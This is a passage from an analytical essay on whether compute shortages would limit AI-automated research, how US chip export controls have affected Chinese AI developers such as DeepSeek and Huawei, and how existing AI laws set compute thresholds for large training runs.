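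The ratio came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute that year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would have little effect, because the regression uses changes within each laboratory. But if laboratories shifted compute from final runs to experiments over the decade, or the other way, both estimates could be far off.

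The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a limit to what more research effort can achieve without more compute. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Developers were also discovering that larger models worked better, which gave them a reason to buy compute regardless of its price. The regression may wrongly attribute some of those purchases to cheap compute.

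If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate. It changed completely, which is evidence against 2.58 but doesn't make an estimate of zero credible. The study shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier model, but it can't determine whether they do.

### Ways round the bottleneck

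People who expect compute to hold back automated research often rely on an elasticity of substitution estimated for other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, with equal weights, unlimited research labour would speed up AI progress only five- or sixfold. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research has more ways to work around a shortage than a factory does. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is as low as thirtyfold. A limit above thirtyfold would put the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

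This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe the ceiling is low. The ceiling also depends on how much weight compute has today. At an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is about fivefold with equal weights, 13-fold if compute has a weight of one third, and 2.6-fold if it has a weight of two thirds.

The most obvious way to save compute is to run smaller experiments. If researchers can predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size, they can try a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. Developers already use scaling laws to make such predictions. But a fixed gain like this raises the number of experiments only once, and Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't change whether a lack of compute eventually limits what more labour can achieve. To keep avoiding that limit, researchers would have to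 predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. Small tests can also mislead, since some of the techniques that Sanderson and colleagues tried lost half their benefit in a model about twice the size.

AI systems can also write more efficient code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability without more chips. The usual reply is that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable. If useful experiments have to match that model's capability, the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

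Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which is good evidence that progress does not strictly require full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress can continue without more compute overall, because laboratories were adding staff and chips throughout, and part of the measured improvement in algorithms came from the growth in scale itself.

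Researchers with better judgement could learn more from the same compute, because they choose more promising ideas and stop failing runs early. Economic estimates miss this because they count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson cites eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, rather than of median ability. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. The saving also has a limit, because a laboratory that already runs only worthwhile experiments, and runs them well, needs more compute to learn faster.

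Firms also adapt to whatever is plentiful. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because firms have time to invent new ways of working. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. Some delays would remain. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and finding the best new way of working may itself take experiments.

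Davidson thinks that finding one way to improve AI with little compute would be enough to make up for the missing compute. He mentions better software around a finished model, and a cycle in which models produce data for their own training. The software takes little compute to test, but nobody knows how much it can improve AI. Generating training data takes a lot of compute, so a laboratory short of chips would struggle to rely on it.

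Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He expects compute to limit progress only after research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

### Slower progress without a ceiling

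Compute can hold research back even without a hard ceiling. Whether AI researchers can keep speeding themselves up depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to produce the next one sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research labour. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that this feedback from better AI to faster research could overcome the diminishing returns.

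Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, treating labour as the only input. Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate that, with fully automated research, efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

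Counting compute as an input lowers r by a factor of three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, if the elasticity is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment. With compute fixed, ten times the labour then raises research effort only 2.2-fold (the cube root of ten).

| | Labour only | Compute fixed, weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
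| Each later doubling | 24% shorter than the last | 46% longer than the last |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | Over 23 years |

The right-hand column depends on uncertain estimates. For language models, the 90% interval for r runs from 1.1 to 3.2, and a value above 3 would still be above 1 after dividing by three. Still, Davidson considers the returns at an elasticity of 1 comfortably high enough for an explosion, but Ho and Whitfill's adjustment suggests that they aren't.

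### What laboratories report about AI assistance

AI already speeds up some research, though most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says this is very likely an overestimate.

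Anthropic also says that AI completed 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. To calculate this, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure is also self-reported, but it is OpenAI's most telling one. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments, so OpenAI was giving up compute it could have used for experiments to get more AI labour.

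Outside evidence suggests smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a METR trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Producing more code also doesn't necessarily speed up research. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days.

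The elasticity of substitution can't be estimated from these figures. If AI has multiplied research labour fourfold, the formula with equal weights gives 1.6 times the research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, twice the effort at 1, and 2.3 times at 2.58. The fourfold figure is so rough that the recent speed-up in Anthropic's capability index, a little under twofold, would fit any of these elasticities. The difference between them would be unmistakable only after labour had grown a thousandfold.

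### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, asks when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. The condition is that three responses multiply to more than 1:

(algorithmic efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

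The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by ten adds about 15 points to a model's score, so an extra point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more research effort yields 15% more efficiency. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

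The estimate of the actual gain combines the fourfold productivity claim with the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach the threshold over the same range, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. In the table, research effort still triples each year, but the growth rate of efficiency varies.

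| Growth in efficiency per year | Source of the figure | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small models at fixed compute | 37% |
| 3× | The standard historical estimate | 15% |
| 10× | A guess that includes later training | 7% |

If the tenfold guess is right, 9% is already enough. But the condition applies when compute has stopped growing, and the lowest figure comes closest to describing that case.

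The 9% is probably too high, because it treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, even though staff still have to share the chips. With equal weights on labour and compute, a fourfold gain in labour adds only 4.4% to research effort per index point if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and 3% if it is 0.5. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips. That loop is slower than the one in software, but a company with fast-growing revenue already benefits from it.

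Progress could also accelerate in only some abilities. The paper predicts that AI will improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. AI might become extremely good at optimising training but improve much more slowly at the long, messy tasks that professionals do. In that case, humanlike AI in the sense used here would arrive later than the benchmarks suggest.

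### More AI researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

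A self-sustaining acceleration needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory can run ever more AI researchers, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits overall progress. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, automating half of them would raise research effort at most sixfold, however many AI researchers were available, while automating 90% would raise the limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

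Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast capability grows. The distribution of task lengths in METR's set implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. To estimate how fast efficiency grows, he combined four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. He then compared both rates with the growth in laboratories' staff. A return above 1 means improvement is fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

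| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli drew the inputs from ranges covering the published evidence, and 49% of the simulations met both conditions. That share isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, so the limit is more likely to be how many AI researchers a laboratory can run than which tasks they can do. Estimates of efficiency progress disagree so much that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

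Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute. Its AI researchers never have to wait for a chip to test an idea, so adding that constraint could only make an explosion harder to reach. The capability estimate also assumes that real research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks. It further assumes that AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon, which isn't true in practice.

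If a laboratory loses half its chips, it keeps all its human researchers, who can try to make up for the loss. If AI does all the research, the same loss halves both the experiments and the researchers, which halves research effort in the formula above at any elasticity. Automation could therefore make research much faster but also more vulnerable to a chip shortage.

### Varying the budget directly

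An experiment could do more to settle this question than another decade of spending records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR study that comes close to such an experiment, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated from interviews with contributors to the project that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

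The result suggests that extra AI labour quickly uses up the easy ideas, at least with current models. It doesn't show that a lack of compute held the agents back, because the budget covered both running the agents and testing their ideas, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. Agents with poor judgement might get stuck even with unlimited chips.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, though they admit this would be expensive. A laboratory could cut the cost by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

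Doubling one input may be too small a change to learn much from. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47% at 2.58, and chance variation in research results could easily hide that difference. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold at the same elasticities. Laboratories could run a trial of that size with AI agents, though few could hire ten times as many people.

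## Export controls on chips as a test of scarcity

Since October 2022, the United States has limited the chips that Chinese developers can buy, while American developers can still buy as many as they can find and afford. If progress depends heavily on compute, the controls should have slowed Chinese AI. This is a messy natural experiment, because the US government has revised the rules almost every year, a lot of restricted hardware has reached China anyway, and Chinese developers can learn from American models.

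### The rules since 2022

The earliest limits covered chipmaking machines and particular firms. The US put Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, on a trade blacklist in 2019, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces most of the chip rules that followed.

| Date | What the US did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
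| October 2022 | Barred sales of advanced AI chips to China | Tightened the rule a year later |
| October 2023 | Barred chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and sales to Chinese companies abroad | Made exceptions for some chips |
| December 2024 | Barred sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China | Still in force |
| January 2025 | Required licences for AI chips worldwide | Said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew it in November 2026 |
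| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Lifted the restriction in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 | Issued licences case by case from spring 2026 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and required licences for five more countries | Gave existing data centres until February 2027 to comply |

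The limits on chipmaking machines remain in place. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to make no chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade.

Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit each version of the rules. It made the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, for the 2022 rule, and the H20, which computes far more slowly but has fast memory, for the 2023 rule. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip. Chinese officials also pressed companies to buy domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a push for domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand.

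Something similar happened with the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. But Nvidia had shipped only small batches of the H200 by its second quarter, and they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. So China's shortage since mid-2025 has been partly its own government's choice.

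The November 2026 rule closes a large gap. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Singapore or Malaysia that it couldn't import. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, 750 H100s perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

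### From a ban to a shortage

A ban reduces supply only after buyers have used up the alternatives, the simplest of which is to buy early. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

Buyers can also use the weaker chips that the rules allow. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the processing power of about 220,000 H100s, or $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the largest alleged smuggling case, servers with better Nvidia chips cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Even if grey-market buyers paid twice that, they got the same processing power for less than half the price of legal chips. The comparison understates the H20's value for running models, where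 its fast memory matters more, but it explains why diverting chips was financially worthwhile.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method, based on known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for undetected ones, gave 530,000, and another, based on reports about the grey market inside China, gave 700,000. The interval is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1,700 watts per chip, that would power about 880,000 H100s, which roughly agrees with Epoch's estimate.

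Rented compute is the largest unknown, because cloud providers don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to be much use.

These channels make China's total hard to pin down.

| Source | What it estimates | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China's total at the end of 2025, implied by the smuggling estimate | About 2 million |
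| ChinaTalk, from supply | Imported, smuggled, domestic and rented chips | 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | Compute needed for China's AI workloads | 2.8 million |
| Institute for Progress | China's total at the end of 2026, 23% of it abroad | 1.7 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents estimates by two analysts who compared figures only after both had finished, though one warns that their errors may have cancelled out. The German investors' article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites a lower total for a later date from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, so the estimates can't all cover the same things.

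There is less disagreement about China's share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates it at about 10% of the compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% for the US.

### Huawei's missing memory

A chip ban gives domestic producers a protected market. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he admits the company can't make enough to meet demand there.

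Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much, because Nvidia makes four times as many chips and each is far more powerful. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

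The 2026 production mix reveals the bottleneck.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and half use no HBM. Logic dies are less scarce than HBM. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the Ascend dies in its baseline scenario would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC could already make 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025. Extra logic capacity would therefore add few finished chips in 2026, but extra HBM would add many. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has even told some customers to find their own memory.

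The controls on memory limit Huawei first, and the controls on chipmaking machines start to limit it as memory becomes easier to get. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, giving it about 200 times Huawei's output (73 × 2.7). Epoch AI expects the gap in HBM to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese memory plants expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to ninefold, leaving it about 100 times ahead.

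These projections depend on SemiAnalysis' forecast of how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand. CXMT's HBM is hard to assess from outside. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, which suggests that Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is, if anything, too high. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

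### DeepSeek's two models

People who argue that the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train. Sanderson and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and performed about as well or slightly worse.

Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama uses all its parameters for every token and took nearly 12 times as many FLOP. DeepSeek therefore got about as many FLOP per hour from each restricted chip as Meta got from each unrestricted one.

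To get more out of its chips, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which lets a chip calculate faster, and compressed the record that the model keeps of earlier text. The eleven-fold gap somewhat overstates the difference in skill between DeepSeek's team and Meta's, because Meta had chosen a simple design that was easy to train.

At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost $5.6 million. This widely reported figure covers one successful training run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the purchase of a cluster. Final runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent about $24–56 million on compute for the whole effort, which is still little for a model of that quality.

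DeepSeek's V3 is weaker evidence about the effect of the controls than people assumed, because it was trained on H800 chips, which were legal to buy until October 2023. The H800 was good enough, and DeepSeek made excellent use of it. Replacing Nvidia chips was harder. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but even with help from Huawei's engineers it couldn't complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia.

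Ascend chips had a larger role in V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, though how large isn't public. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend, and Reuters reported that the chips did some of the training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) concludes that Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of the work after the main training run, but finds no proof that they did the main run.

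V4's best-documented savings are in running the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's record of a million-token text takes up about 2% of the memory that a common design needs, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further reductions. China's chip industry lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than anything else, so an architecture that needs less of it helps DeepSeek more than it would help its American competitors.

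Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to a transcript that leaked in July 2026, he gave investors the same diagnosis at a meeting that May (Trivium China, *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck*, 2026). Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread.

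Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Most had arrived in the previous two months, probably too late for V4's main training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 87 times as many. Liang reportedly added that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. His remark suggests that by 2026 money had become a problem too, although a founder raising money has reason to stress how much compute he needs.

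### Training models and serving users

The controls hurt training more than everyday use of models. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when serving users, and eight to ten in frontier training. The speed of writing an answer depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Nvidia's chips are only about twice as fast as Huawei's at this. Training needs far more arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one faulty machine can delay all the others.

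DeepSeek reportedly has 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the traffic went to the small one. He infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day. DeepSeek can therefore probably serve those customers on Chinese hardware, at least if many accept the smaller model, though its free chatbot adds to the load.

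Chinese chips can also train large models, though slowly. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham finds Meituan's claim technically plausible and estimates that the run lasted about a month, but nobody outside the company has verified the claim. LongCat scores about as well as smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

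He also considers Kimi K3, a stronger model from Moonshot. If K3 was trained on as much text as LongCat, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to do this, and perhaps as many as 146 if the chips failed often. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. By Epoch AI's estimates, 50,000 is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Huawei will make in 2026, and the final training run uses only a small part of the compute needed to develop a new model. China could equip one or two laboratories on this scale, but hardly a dozen.

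A Chinese company may have enough chips for its customers even if China has too few overall. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and weaker demand could explain much of the gap, but a company short of chips also has less to sell, and so less revenue to buy more. The November rule may push Chinese laboratories to train models at home and serve more of their users from abroad, as SemiAnalysis expects.

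### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap looks very different depending on whether one measures inputs or results.

| Measure | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of the world's | About 10% | 7× |
| Compute for one large training run | GPT-4.5: 1–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Kimi K3: about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4–25× |
| Parameters used per token in the largest models | About 800 billion | Tens of billions | About 10× |
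| Capability | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 2026 | At least 5 months |

The figures in the second row are estimates, and the third row comes from the remarks attributed to Liang. GPT-4.5 came out more than a year before K3, so the gap between training runs from the same time is probably wider. The last row uses Epoch AI's judgement that Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5. Some Western commentators have called K3 a frontier-class model, and if they are right, the lag would be shorter.

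Epoch AI expects the hardware gap to widen, with Nvidia's best chip going from about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's to 17.5 times as much in 2027. There is no sign so far that the gap in capability is widening similarly. V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B five months after Meta released it, though Llama wasn't the best American model at the time. K2.6 took about as long, or somewhat longer, to reach GPT-5's level.

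A large gap in compute and a small gap in time are compatible. If two countries use equally good methods and one has R times less training compute, it reaches each level of capability later by

lag = ln R / ln g

where g is the yearly growth of effective compute, 12.3-fold if algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Gap in training compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 5× | 8 months |
| 10× | 11 months |
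| 25× | 15 months |

The whole field moves so fast that a tenfold shortage of chips sets a developer back by less than a year. That lag grows only if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power grows. An effective chip ban would therefore produce a steady lag of roughly a year between Chinese and American models.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of relaxing the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million of them would multiply a stock of two million H100-equivalents by 2.5. If training runs grew in proportion, Chinese models would gain about four months. The 900,000 chips the US has approved would add less than two months, even if all were H200s and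 all arrived. A few laboratories might gain much more if they got most of the chips.

### Did the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' access to compute is what those companies did to get around them. They paid several times the normal price for computing power, sustained a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars, and rented chips across Southeast Asia. They wouldn't have done this if more compute had been of little use to them, but it is harder to say whether it would have produced much better models.

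Timing is one difficulty, because most Chinese models to date have relied on hardware that the controls hadn't yet reached, including H800s, stockpiled memory and rented clusters. If AI progress slows two or three years after compute does, as Redwood Research guessed, the effects of the memory ban would appear in 2027. People who declared the controls a failure when V3 came out were judging a rule with loopholes that Washington had already started to close.

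Laboratories that are behind can reuse the leaders' methods and train on the output of the leaders' models, which makes the chip shortage look less harmful than it is. China's short lag therefore partly reflects how quickly AI knowledge spreads, and it gives little idea of how fast Chinese laboratories would advance with nobody to follow.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek has also published new methods. If a laboratory keeps its staff but has only a tenth of the research compute, the earlier formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, leaves it with 18% of its research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 46% at 2.58. DeepSeek's record seems to fit the higher figures better, but an exceptionally good team could have produced the same record even if the elasticity were low. A small survey cited by Forethought suggests that a team of top researchers advances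 six times as fast as a median one. If so, talent could hide most of the effect of a tenfold shortage of compute.

Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought with free access to them, but it might still have bought fewer than the US did. Chinese AI companies earn far less, and their government has turned away American chips that it could have had. Part of the sevenfold gap in compute would therefore probably exist without any export controls. Plenty of compute also doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier, since Meta had ample access to chips and DeepSeek still caught up with its best model.

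The controls have probably delayed Chinese models by months, and they have clearly made training more expensive. Sanderson and colleagues are right that such controls can't stop progress altogether. But a delay of months is about what one would expect from the compute gap, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

The November rule has just begun a stricter test. Before it, the Institute for Progress expected China to add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2027, half of them through remote access. The rule would reduce that to 650,000 if it ended all of the new renting, or to 975,000 if it ended half. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Several Chinese laboratories are reportedly slowing from one release every six months to one a year or fewer. Because the HBM stockpile is also running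 out, Chinese models released in 2027 and 2028 should be better evidence of the effects of scarcity than any released so far.

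## Legal limits on AI training and research

Unlike export controls, which limit who can buy chips, a law on training would limit what developers may do with the chips they already have. It could slow every developer in a country at once. So far, the main AI laws in force in Europe, China and the United States require developers of the largest models to test them, publish safety plans or report accidents, but none caps the compute used in a training run.

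### What existing laws require

Most of these laws use a compute threshold to identify the models that need attention, because developers know how much compute a training run will take before anyone knows what the model can do.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report large training runs and safety-test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
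| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force, with duties on these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

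A training run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would take 29,000 H100s 100 days and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run at the EU's threshold would cost a tenth as much. DeepSeek's V3 falls below both thresholds. Kimi K3 probably exceeds only the EU's, and GPT-4.5 probably exceeds both.

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this. If a model seems dangerous enough, the Commission can restrict its sale or order the developer to withdraw it. This is the strongest power in the table, but it applies only to the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a company that lost access to Europe could keep training and sell elsewhere. China also controls access to its market, requiring providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch.

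The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

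### Delays and costs so far

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In 2024, Meta withheld its new image-handling Llama models from the EU, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation. Both cases mainly involved privacy law. The AI Act probably caused neither, since its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

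Those delays also affected customers more than research. Both companies had already trained their models and went on to train better ones. A late release could slow research indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, but losing one market for a few months would have little effect on companies this rich.

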